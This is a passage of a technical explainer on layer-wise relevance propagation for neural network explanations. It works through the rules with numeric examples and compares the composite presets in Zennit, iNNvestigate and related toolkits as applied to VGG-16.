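# Composite rule presets for layer-wise relevance propagation and the evidence for them

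## How layer-wise relevance propagation works and what each rule does

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the score that the network computed for one answer and divides it among the inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Each input's share of the score is called its relevance. For images, software usually draws the shares as a heatmap, with red for pixels that raised the score and blue for pixels that lowered it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) described it as popular and widely used.

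LRP is more a framework than a single formula, because the user has to choose a rule for each layer of the network. A rule is a formula for dividing a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, and different rules can produce very different heatmaps for the same prediction.

### The backward pass

Most LRP work deals with image classifiers built as a stack of layers. A neuron $k$ multiplies each activation $a_j$ from the layer below by a weight $w_{jk}$, sums the products, and adds a constant, the bias $b_k$. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a dense (or fully connected) layer, every neuron is connected to every neuron in the layer below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron is connected only to a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every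 position in the image. VGG-16, a network used often in this literature, has many convolutional layers followed by a few dense ones, the last of which outputs one score per class.

LRP starts after an ordinary forward pass. The user picks a class, sets the relevance of its output neuron to that neuron's raw score (before conversion to a probability), and sets the relevance of every other output to zero. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016; last updated 2019), a coding guide, uses a photograph of a castle that VGG-16 scores at about 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". LRP therefore distributes about 11.0 units of relevance to explain "castle", and has to be run again from the output layer, starting with 9.5, to explain "church".

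Write $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, and $z_k = \sum_j z_{jk} + b_k$ for the total. The rule splits the relevance $R_k$ into messages $R_{j \leftarrow k}$, one for each neuron that feeds $k$. A neuron in the lower layer usually feeds many neurons above it, and its own relevance is the sum of the messages that come down to it:

$$R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

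The procedure then repeats at each lower layer until it reaches the pixels. It takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, with no sampling or runs on altered images. For the common rules, Montavon's code takes four steps per layer: compute the totals, divide each neuron's relevance by its total, send the quotients back through the weights, and multiply by the activations.

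Layers without weights need their own conventions. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. For max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a small window, Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the neuron with that activation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, preferred to divide it in proportion to the activations in the window, and Montavon's coding guide replaces max-pooling with average-pooling for the backward pass. Users normally merge batch normalization, which rescales activations, into the neighbouring convolutional or dense layer before running LRP, a step called canonization.

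### Conservation

The property that gives the numbers their meaning is conservation. If the messages from each neuron add up to that neuron's relevance, then the total is the same at every layer, and the pixel shares add up to the score:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_i R_i$$

Montavon, Samek and Müller compare the conservation of relevance to current in an electrical circuit, where Kirchhoff's law holds at each node and therefore for the whole circuit. Because relevance is conserved, one can add up the relevance of all the pixels in a region and treat the sum as that region's share of the score.

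In practice the sum is only approximately right, for reasons a single neuron can illustrate. Suppose inputs A, B and C contribute 4, 1 and −3 to a neuron without a bias, so its total is 2, and suppose its relevance is also 2. Dividing this relevance in proportion to the contributions gives the inputs 4, 1 and −3, which add up to the neuron's relevance of 2.

If the neuron has a bias of 2, its total becomes 4. With a relevance of 4, the inputs still get 4, 1 and −3, and the bias gets the other 2. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, treat the bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1. That neuron has no inputs, so its share never reaches a pixel. If the bias is −1 instead, the total and the relevance are 1, but the inputs still receive shares that sum to 2. Bach and colleagues give the general formula for the inputs' combined share,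 $R_k (1 - b_k / z_k)$. Some rules, especially the epsilon rule, are also designed to remove relevance.

Conservation alone is not enough to choose a rule. Bach and colleagues showed this with a counterexample that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the neuron above, this gives 1, 0.25 and 0.75. These sum to exactly 2, as conservation requires, but C now looks like the second-largest reason for the neuron's activity, even though it reduced that activity. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas satisfy, so choosing a formula requires other criteria.

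### What each rule does to one neuron

The same neuron, without a bias and with a relevance of 2, comes out as follows under the rules that matter most in practice. (The box rule needs pixel values as well as contributions, so its numbers come later.)

| Rule | A (contributes 4) | B (contributes 1) | C (contributes −3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 1.6 |
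| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 3.08 | 0.77 | −1.85 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 | 2 |
| Z-plus | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Flat | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |

LRP-0, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues write as LRP-z, is plain proportional division:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k} R_k$$

The rule preserves the contributions' signs, their proportions and (biases aside) their sum. But when contributions nearly cancel, the shares can be much larger than the relevance being split. If C contributed −4.9 instead of −3, the total would be 0.1, and a relevance of 2 would split into 80, 20 and −98. In a ReLU network, the relevance arriving at such a neuron tends to shrink along with its total, so the extreme case is rarer than one would expect from the formula. Even in the mild case in the table, though, the rule turns 2 units of relevance into positive and negative shares whose absolute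 values total 8, and this can happen again at the next layer down.

Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, note that in a network with only ReLU activations, applying LRP-0 at every layer is equivalent to Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. If $R_k$ at some layer equals the activation of $k$ times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, as is trivially true at the top layer, then $R_k / z_k$ is the gradient, because the activation of an active ReLU neuron equals $z_k$. LRP-0 multiplies this gradient by $w_{jk}$ and sums over $k$, which by the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to $a_j$, and then multiplies the result by $a_j$. The relevance one layer down is therefore also activation times gradient, and the same holds at every layer down to the pixels.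 LRP-0 used throughout a deep ReLU network therefore has the same faults as the gradient.

The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator, with the sign of the total so that it always pushes the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_k)} R_k$$

In the table, all three shares shrink by the same factor, 2/2.5, and 0.4 units of relevance are lost. The epsilon rule therefore preserves the relative shares within a neuron, but it reduces the relevance passed on by some neurons more than others. With ε = 0.5, a neuron whose total is 20 passes on about 98% of its relevance, while one whose total is 0.1 passes on 17%. Neurons whose inputs nearly cancel drop out of the explanation, which Samek, Arras and colleagues describe as a sparsifying effect in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. The lost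 relevance also means that the pixel shares no longer add up to the score, and if ε is very large, no relevance gets through.

Whether a given ε is large depends on the typical size of the totals in a layer. Authors set ε on different scales, so two papers that both report "LRP-epsilon" may have done rather different things. Samek and colleagues use a fixed 0.001 in a recurrent network for text. For a total of 2, this is nearly the same as LRP-0, with added protection against division by zero. Montavon's guide sets ε to 0.1 or 0.25 times the root mean square of the layer's totals, which removes much more relevance.

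The alpha-beta rule, which Bach and colleagues offered as a way to stabilize the division without leaking relevance, handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_j z_{jk}^{+}} - \beta \frac{z_{jk}^{-}}{\sum_j z_{jk}^{-}} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $z^+$ is the positive part of a contribution and $z^-$ is the negative part. With α = 2, β = 1 and a neuron relevance of 2, the inputs with positive contributions share 4 units of relevance and those with negative contributions share −2. These shares keep the signs of the contributions and add up to the neuron's relevance. Each denominator sums terms of only one sign, so cancellation cannot bring it close to zero.

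The rule ignores how large the positive contributions are relative to the negative ones. C receives −2 in the table, and it would still receive −2 if its contribution were −0.03, because it is the only negative input and the negative side always receives −β times the relevance. If no input contributes negatively, the second fraction adds nothing, and A and B share 4 units instead of 2 unless the software handles that case.

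The sign of β depends on which convention a paper uses. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, like Bach and colleagues originally, put a plus sign between the two fractions and require α + β = 1, so the setting in the table has β = −1 in their papers. Most later authors use a minus sign. Recent papers still differ, as *EVO-LRP* (2025) has α − β = 1 with β at least zero, while *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) has α + β = 1. Putting α = 2 and β = 1 into the version with the plus sign triples the relevance at every layer and makes C's share positive.

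Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_j z_{jk}^{+}} R_k$$

A and B keep their ratio of four to one, and C gets nothing. If the score at the top is positive, every share in the layers below is positive or zero, so the total absolute relevance never grows. The rule is also convenient because it has no parameter to tune. But it ignores inhibition. A and B would get the same 1.6 and 0.4 if C contributed −4.9 or did not exist, and a heatmap from this rule alone cannot mark a pixel as evidence against the class.

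The gamma rule sits between LRP-0 and z-plus. Samek and colleagues credit it to Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview chapter of 2019. It increases positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and leaves negative ones as they are:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_j a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})} R_k$$

Samek and colleagues also include the bias in the denominator and treat it the same way. With γ = 0.25, the contributions count as 5, 1.25 and −3, and the relevance is divided in that proportion. C's share is still negative but smaller in size than under LRP-0, and the shares still sum to 2. At γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0, and as γ grows without limit it approaches z-plus. Unlike the alpha-beta rule with β = 1, it gives an inhibiting input a share that depends on how strongly it inhibits. It also does well in the case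 that breaks LRP-0. When C contributes −4.9, the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 gives shares of about 7.4, 1.9 and −7.3, whereas LRP-0 gives 80, 20 and −98. The drawback is that the shares no longer match the actual contributions, and the size of the mismatch depends on the chosen γ.

This formula assumes that activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. If an activation is negative, a positive weight produces a negative contribution, and the rule would strengthen that contribution when it should strengthen positive ones. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a generalized version that strengthens the contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total, whatever the signs of the activation and weight.

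### Rules for the input layer

The assumption of non-negative inputs fails most often at the pixels. In Montavon's example with handwritten digits, black is −1 and white is +1. The usual preprocessing for VGG-16 subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so about half of the scale is negative there too. Zero then means mid-grey in the first case and roughly the average colour in the second. A rule that multiplies by the pixel value gives such a pixel no relevance, however much the network relies on it.

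The box rule (z-B in many papers) takes account of the lowest value $l_i$ and the highest value $h_i$ that a pixel can have:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{x_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^{+} - h_i w_{ik}^{-}}{\sum_i \left( x_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^{+} - h_i w_{ik}^{-} \right)} R_k$$

The numerator is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance from a reference value, which is the pixel's lowest possible value if the weight is positive and its highest if the weight is negative. In both cases, the reference is the value that would reduce the neuron's input the most.

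Let A, B and C be pixels between −1 and 1, with values 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6 and weights 5, −2 and −5. Their contributions are 4, 1 and −3. The box rule's numerators are 9, 3 and 2, so a relevance of 2 divides into about 1.29, 0.43 and 0.29. The shares add up to 2 before rounding, and none can be negative, so each keeps the sign of the relevance from the layer above. C gets a small positive share even though it lowered the total, because at 0.6 it lowered the total less than a pixel at full brightness would have. This is defensible, but it measures each contribution against the lowest that pixel could have made, whereas LRP-0 uses the contribution itself.

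The flat rule ignores values and weights altogether and gives each of the $n_k$ inputs of a neuron the same amount:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{1}{n_k} R_k$$

This rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, so each input in the table receives 0.67. The result reflects only which inputs the neuron is connected to. This is still useful in a convolutional layer, because each neuron covers a small patch and the relevance from above already differs between patches. The resulting heatmap is smoother and coarser. Samek and colleagues recommend the rule for highlighting patches rather than the features inside them. In a dense layer, every neuron is connected to every input, so the rule would spread all relevance evenly and erase the explanation. Kohlbrenner and colleagues call it unsuitable there for this reason.

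### From one rule to several

A uniform rule is a single rule applied to every layer of the network, while a composite assigns different rules to different layers by their type or position. A preset is a named composite that a toolkit provides with default parameters, such as EpsilonPlusFlat in Zennit, a PyTorch library.

LRP originally used the same rule in every layer. Bach and colleagues' algorithm for neural networks loops over the layers and applies either the epsilon rule or the alpha-beta rule throughout. Later advice addressed which single rule suits which network. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon, Samek and Müller reported that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow image classifier, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. They suggested starting with z-plus in all hidden layers and switching to α = 2, β = 1 if the user needed negative relevance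 or found the heatmaps too diffuse. Even this was not quite uniform, because they paired z-plus with the box rule at the pixels. They also briefly mentioned that one could choose the rule at each layer by some measure of heatmap quality.

Some researchers still use one rule throughout a network. Samek and colleagues suggest z-plus in every hidden layer as a default to try on an unfamiliar ReLU network, mostly because it has no parameters to tune. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta on a fixed model, so that any difference in the explanations had to come from the rule.

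Researchers began using composites for image classifiers before anybody had measured whether they were better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that several papers used the same arrangement, with epsilon with a small constant (or LRP-0) in the dense layers near the output, alpha-beta with α of 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, and flat or box at the input. Montavon's guide has a variant for VGG-16 that also switches rules partway through the convolutional layers, using LRP-0 in the dense layers, epsilon in the upper convolutional layers, gamma with γ = 0.25 in the lower ones, and the box rule for the pixels.

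## The presets in iNNvestigate, Zennit and other toolkits

The main LRP toolkits include preset composites, so users rarely have to write their own. They need to supply little more than a preset's name and a trained network. The usual preset names come from iNNvestigate, a library for Keras networks, and from Zennit. These presets roughly implement the arrangement that Kohlbrenner and colleagues found in the literature, with one rule for dense layers, another for convolutional layers and sometimes a third for the input pixels.

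### The presets and their defaults

Zennit 1.0.0 has five LRP presets and iNNvestigate has four. A dash means that the first layer gets the same rule as any other layer of its type.

| Preset | Toolkit | First layer | Other convolutional layers | Dense layers | Default ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | Zennit | – | z-plus | epsilon | 0.000001 |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | Zennit | flat | z-plus | epsilon | 0.000001 |
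| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | Zennit | – | alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | epsilon | 0.000001 |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | Zennit | flat | alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | epsilon | 0.000001 |
| EpsilonGammaBox | Zennit | box | gamma (γ = 0.25) | epsilon | 0.000001 |
| LRPSequentialPresetA | iNNvestigate | – | alpha-beta (α = 1, β = 0) | epsilon | 0.1 |
| LRPSequentialPresetB | iNNvestigate | – | alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | epsilon | 0.1 |
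| LRPSequentialPresetAFlat | iNNvestigate | flat | as preset A | epsilon | as preset A |
| LRPSequentialPresetBFlat | iNNvestigate | flat | as preset B | epsilon | as preset B |

The rules in iNNvestigate's presets are harder to establish than those in Zennit's. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) introduced the library in *iNNvestigate neural networks!* with three forms of LRP (LRP-0, epsilon and alpha-beta) and did not mention presets. The API documentation lists all four presets by name and shows the default epsilon of A and B, but it does not describe their rules, which have to be found in the source code or learned from people who used the presets. The mapping for A and B in the table comes from *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021). The researchers explained their network with preset B and left out preset A because its results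 were less significant on their data. Judging by their names, the flat variants are A and B with the flat rule at the input.

Preset A uses the same rules as EpsilonPlus, and preset B uses the same rules as EpsilonAlpha2Beta1. EpsilonGammaBox has no counterpart in iNNvestigate, since none of the LRP analyzers in the library's documentation uses the gamma rule. Users can add the box rule to either preset by specifying a pair of pixel bounds for the input layer.

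The same arrangement is also used for purposes other than heatmaps. *ECQx* (2021), a paper on compressing networks, uses relevance to help decide how to simplify the weights, and applies epsilon to dense layers and alpha-beta with β = 1 to convolutional ones. It contrasts this with earlier pruning work by Yeom and colleagues, who used β = 0 for both types of layer. Setting β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which Zennit's ExcitationBackprop composite also applies to every dense and convolutional layer.

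EpsilonGammaBox is the only preset that needs information about the data, because the box rule uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Zennit's tutorial *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* computes them by normalizing 0 and 1 in the same way as the image. With the usual ImageNet constants, this gives about −2.12 to 2.25 for red, −2.04 to 2.43 for green and −1.80 to 2.64 for blue. Several code examples for Zennit use −3 and 3 instead, which suit the random numbers they take as input but are wrong for photographs. With the correct bounds, a pixel with no red receives no relevance through a positive weight on its red channel, because its red value equals the lower bound. With a lower bound of −3, that value is 0.88 above the bound, so the pixel receives some relevance.

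### How Zennit assigns rules to layers

A Zennit composite is essentially an ordered list of pairs, each containing a layer type and a rule. For each layer in the network, Zennit uses the first pair that fits. EpsilonPlusFlat, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat and EpsilonGammaBox have a second list that Zennit uses only for the first layer. Users can override a preset by adding their own pairs to the start of either list, or assign rules to individual layers by name.

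The presets therefore consider a layer's position only at the input. They choose all other rules by layer type, so the second convolutional layer of a network gets the same rule as the thirteenth.

Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains how layers without weights are handled. Activation functions such as ReLU get the Pass rule, which passes relevance on unchanged. Average-pooling layers and layers that add two branches get the Norm rule, which divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. Max-pooling gets no rule. Zennit works by replacing PyTorch's gradient computation, so a layer without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient. For max-pooling, that gradient goes entirely to the largest input, as Bach and colleagues prescribed.

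The default does more harm in residual networks, where a block's input skips ahead and is added to its output. Many of these networks do the addition with a plain plus sign, but Zennit can attach rules only to PyTorch modules, the building blocks that a programmer declares when defining a network. This leaves no module to attach Norm to. The gradient of a sum is 1 with respect to each term, so both branches would receive the full relevance and the total would double. Zennit's canonizer for ResNet, a widely used residual network, avoids this by replacing the plus sign with an explicit addition module.

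Zennit's documentation is inconsistent about which layer gets the box rule in EpsilonGammaBox. According to the API reference, the rule applies to the first convolutional layer, but according to the guide to composites, it applies to the first layer with weights, whether dense or convolutional. These descriptions are equivalent for an ordinary image classifier but not for a network made only of dense layers.

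### VGG-16, layer by layer

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, with max-pooling after each block, and then three dense layers. With the convolutional layers numbered from the input upwards, Zennit's two best-known presets and the recipe in Montavon's coding guide assign rules as follows.

| Part of VGG-16 | EpsilonPlusFlat | EpsilonGammaBox | Montavon's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layers 1–3 | epsilon, ε = 0.000001 | epsilon, ε = 0.000001 | LRP-0 |
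| Convolutional layers 8–13 | z-plus | gamma, γ = 0.25 | epsilon, ε = 0.25 × root mean square of the totals |
| Convolutional layers 2–7 | z-plus | gamma, γ = 0.25 | gamma, γ = 0.25 |
| Convolutional layer 1 | flat | box | box |
| Max-pooling | all to the largest input | all to the largest input | treated as average-pooling |
| ReLU | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Montavon starts the backward pass from the class score, which is 11.0 for the castle. In Zennit the user supplies the starting relevance, which in the VGG and ResNet tutorial is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. Every rule here scales with the relevance it receives, so starting from 1 instead of the score changes the heatmap only by a constant factor, and each pixel's value becomes a fraction of the score instead of an amount. If the score is negative, that factor is negative too, so every sign reverses and evidence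 for and against the class swap colours.

Relevance then passes through the three dense layers under the epsilon rule. With the default setting, this rule is practically LRP-0, so the activations entering the dense layers can receive positive or negative relevance. The relevance of each of these activations nearly equals the activation times its gradient, by the argument given earlier for networks that use LRP-0 throughout. EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonGammaBox are identical up to this point, so they produce the same map at the last max-pooling layer.

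The two presets differ in the convolutional layers. Under EpsilonPlusFlat, the next twelve layers use z-plus, which preserves the sign of the relevance it divides. Negative relevance from the dense layers can still reach the pixels, but it partly cancels against positive relevance wherever messages of both signs meet at the same neuron. Under EpsilonGammaBox, the same twelve layers can also give negative shares to their own inhibiting inputs, so blue areas in the heatmap may come from any depth.

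At the first convolutional layer, each neuron covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so the flat rule divides the neuron's relevance into 27 equal shares. The three colour values of a pixel receive the same amount (leaving aside the image border), and the blurring extends only one pixel in each direction. The box rule treats the 27 inputs differently according to their weights and values.

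Some of this can be checked against Julia-XAI's *Creating an LRP Analyzer*, the guide to a Julia package with presets of the same names. The guide applies EpsilonPlusFlat to LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and prints the relevance at each layer. A neuron in the corner of the first convolutional layer has a relevance of about −0.0000376. Its filter covers 25 pixels, and the corner pixel, which no other filter position covers, gets −0.0000015, a twenty-fifth of that. The negative sign confirms that z-plus in the convolutional layers does not make the heatmap positive.

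### What the epsilon in the name does

All nine presets use the epsilon rule in the dense layers, but their default values of $\varepsilon$ differ by up to a factor of 100,000. Ignoring biases, a neuron with pre-activation $z$ passes on the fraction $|z| / (|z| + \varepsilon)$ of its relevance. The table includes $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the default in the R package innsight.

| Default ε | Total of 0.1 | Total of 1 | Total of 10 |
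|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (Zennit) | 99.999% | 99.9999% | 99.99999% |
| 0.01 (innsight) | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 (iNNvestigate, presets A and B) | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Zennit's default constant prevents division by zero but has no other visible effect on a heatmap. The rule sparsifies relevance only if the constant is about as large as the totals of the neurons that are to drop out. iNNvestigate's constant of 0.1 has some of this effect. The output neuron for the castle, with a total near 11, would lose under 1% of its relevance, while a neuron in a lower layer with a total of 0.1 would lose half.

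Because epsilon is fixed at 0.1, doubling all the totals in a layer of a ReLU network and halving the weights above weakens epsilon's effect without changing the network's predictions. An example in Zennit's tutorial avoids this by scaling an epsilon of 0.1 to the size of the totals, but the user has to select this scaling explicitly.

Even within iNNvestigate, the default epsilon varies. It is 0.0000001 in the analyzer that applies the epsilon rule to every layer, but 0.1 in presets A and B. Someone who compares that analyzer with either preset at default settings changes the rule in the convolutional layers and, without noticing, the strength of epsilon in the dense ones.

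Preset B and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 may disagree even with the same epsilon. Koenen and Wright, who wrote innsight, ran LRP-0, the epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule in several toolkits on the same networks. innsight's results matched those of Zennit and of Captum, a general explanation library for PyTorch, to well within one part in a million. iNNvestigate also matched on LRP-0 and epsilon, apart from a few deviations, but its alpha-beta results differed markedly in networks with biases. Koenen and Wright traced this to how iNNvestigate assigns biases to the positive and negative sides of the formula. VGG-16, the network researchers use most to test these presets, has a bias in every layer with weights, so the difference would arise there.

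With z-plus, for example, suppose the neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −3 has a bias of 2 and a relevance of 4. If the bias counts among the positive contributions, A and B receive 2.29 and 0.57, and the bias absorbs 1.14. If the software sets the bias to zero for the backward pass, which is an option in Zennit, A and B receive 3.2 and 0.8. The ratio between A and B is the same either way, but when the bias is counted, neurons with large positive biases pass on less relevance than others in the layer, which changes the heatmap.

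### The preset and the published recipe

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021), which presents Zennit, calls EpsilonGammaBox a "best-practice" rule set and cites the 2019 overview chapter by Montavon and colleagues. Montavon's coding guide accompanies that chapter and follows its strategy for choosing rules. As the table for VGG-16 shows, the guide's code differs from the preset on six of the thirteen convolutional layers, using the epsilon rule instead of gamma for layers 8 to 13.

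The names are also misleading about where the preset and the guide agree. In the dense layers, the preset uses an epsilon so small that the rule matches the guide's LRP-0. In the upper convolutional layers, the guide uses an epsilon large enough to have a visible effect, and the preset has no equivalent stage.

The example neuron in the table of rules has a total of 2. If that is typical of its layer, a quarter of the root mean square is 0.5, the ε in that table, and the guide's version loses a fifth of the relevance. The preset's version loses none but gives less weight to the inhibiting input. A neuron whose total is only a tenth of the typical size would pass on 29% of its relevance in the guide's version and all of it in the preset's.

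The guide's code applies the same epsilon to the two pooling layers in the upper half of the network, which makes eight layers in all, and the losses compound. If every neuron had a typical total, the eight layers would together pass on $0.8^8$, or about 17%, of the relevance. The real figure is probably higher, since relevance tends to collect at neurons with large totals, but the pixel shares will still sum to well below the class score. Under EpsilonGammaBox, only the biases and a negligible epsilon make that sum differ from the score. Anyone who reads a region's total relevance as a share of the score will get different answers from the two versions.

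Zennit and the guide's code also differ, to a lesser extent, in how they handle max-pooling. Suppose a pooling window has activations of 5, 4, 1 and 0 and a relevance of 10. Zennit assigns all 10 to the first position. The guide's code treats the layer as average-pooling and assigns 5, 4, 1 and 0 to the four positions, minus any relevance absorbed by epsilon. VGG-16 has five max-pooling layers, so the guide's code has spread relevance over more positions by the time it reaches the pixels.

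The underlying difference is that the guide assigns rules by depth, while the presets assign them by layer type. The guide's first example is a digit classifier with only dense layers, but the rules still change from output to input, with gamma at 0.1 in one of the lower layers and box at the pixels. EpsilonGammaBox would use epsilon for every dense layer above the first.

The opposite case, a network with no dense layers, appears in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021). After canonization, its classifier had only max-pooling layers and convolutional layers with leaky ReLU activations, which scale negative values down instead of setting them to zero. The researchers extended the gamma rule to negative activations and set γ to 0.25 for layers 1 to 17 and to 0 for layers 18 to 35, which makes the rule equivalent to LRP-0 in the upper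 half. EpsilonGammaBox would have applied gamma at every convolutional layer after the first and used neither LRP-0 nor epsilon.

A good result for the 2019 recipe is not automatically a good result for EpsilonGammaBox, or the reverse, though these differences don't make the preset wrong. If a paper reports only "the LRP composite of Montavon and colleagues", readers can't tell which of the two it used. Zennit users who want the published version can assign the rules by layer name, with an epsilon that scales with the totals, but they also have to change how max-pooling behaves.

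### RelevancePropagation.jl, innsight and Captum

RelevancePropagation.jl, the Julia package behind the LeNet-5 example, has all five of Zennit's presets under the same names. Julia-XAI's *API Reference* lists each one in full, with the same defaults of 0.000001 for epsilon and 0.25 for gamma. The package also starts from a relevance of 1 unless the user asks for the score. It nominally applies LRP-0 to max-pooling, but the LeNet-5 printout shows all the relevance of each pooled value going to one position in its window, as in Zennit.

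The Julia presets apply the flat or box rule to the first layer only if it is convolutional, whereas Zennit's flat presets apply the flat rule to any first layer with weights. In a network of dense layers, Zennit's EpsilonPlusFlat would therefore give every input the same relevance, producing a blank heatmap. The Julia preset of the same name would apply the epsilon rule to every layer, which is almost the same as Gradient×Input at the default epsilon value.

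The Julia package can also assign rules by position, such as to the first few layers or any other range, which makes the 2019 recipe easier to write. One example in its documentation applies the flat rule to every convolutional layer among the first seven layers of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, whereas the presets would apply it to only one. Without a composite, the package applies LRP-0 to every layer, and its guide advises against relying on that default.

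Networks with batch normalization need canonization before any of these presets will work as intended, and the toolkits behave differently if the user omits it. Zennit's presets have no rule for batch normalization layers, so such a layer keeps its ordinary gradient and multiplies the relevance by its scaling factor. The Julia presets skip the layer and pass the relevance on unchanged. This can still happen after the user calls the Julia package's canonization function, which merges a batch normalization layer into the preceding convolutional layer only if there is no activation function between them.

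The R package innsight supports composites but has no named presets. According to its reference page, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, the user supplies a list with a rule for each type of layer, and any type missing from the list gets LRP-0. Only the epsilon and alpha-beta rules take a parameter, so the gamma rule is unavailable. No layer type is specific to the first layer, so a user can reproduce EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 but not the presets that use the flat or box rule at the input.

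Captum lets the user set a rule for each layer by hand and has no LRP presets. The only specific rule that its main LRP file imports is epsilon, which suggests that it runs a uniform epsilon rule by default. Anders and colleagues complained that setting up the recommended defaults from there takes a lot of work. Captum also has a useful check that subtracts the model's output from the sum of the pixel shares. The difference should be zero if the rules conserve relevance, so a user can see how much was lost to epsilon or the biases.

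## The theoretical and visual case for changing the rule with depth

The case for composites starts with the problems of using LRP-0 in every layer. In a ReLU network, this produces the same map as Gradient×Input, so any fault in a deep network's gradient also appears in the heatmap.

### Why uniform LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

Gradient×Input makes sense for a linear model because the score is a sum of pixel values times weights, so each product is exactly what that pixel contributed to the score. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) contrasts this with sensitivity analysis, which uses only the squared or absolute weight. It therefore gives a pixel the same relevance whether or not the feature it records is present in the image.

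A ReLU network is linear in pieces. As long as the same neurons stay active, the score is a linear function of the pixels, and LRP-0 recovers the terms of that function one layer at a time. The earlier argument, that LRP-0 turns activation times gradient at one layer into activation times gradient at the layer below, fits on one line, with $f$ for the score:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} \, a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \sum_{k:\, z_k > 0} w_{jk} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

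For active neurons, $a_k$ and $z_k$ cancel. Inactive neurons drop out, and the last step applies the chain rule. The equivalence still holds with max-pooling if all the relevance goes to the largest input, because the gradient goes there too. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit Shrikumar and colleagues with first noting the equivalence in 2016.

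In a toy network, LRP-0 gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. The inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and three hidden neurons apply a ReLU to $3x_1 - 2x_2$, $-x_1 + 3x_2$ and $x_1 - 4x_2$. Their activations $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are 4, 1 and 0, so the score $2h_1 - 3h_2 + 5h_3$ is 5. LRP-0 assigns relevances of 8, −3 and 0 to the hidden neurons, and 18 and −13 to the inputs. The gradient is 9 for $x_1$ and −13 for $x_2$, and multiplying it by the inputs also gives 18 and −13.

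For the two maps to be identical in a network with biases, the denominator $z_k$ must include the biases, and each map's total then generally differs from the score. For example, if the first hidden neuron has a bias of 1, the score rises to 7. Both methods still give the inputs 18 and −13, which sum to 5, and the bias absorbs the other 2. If the software leaves the bias out of the denominator, the inputs get 21 and −14, which sum to the score but no longer match Gradient×Input.

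### Gradient shattering

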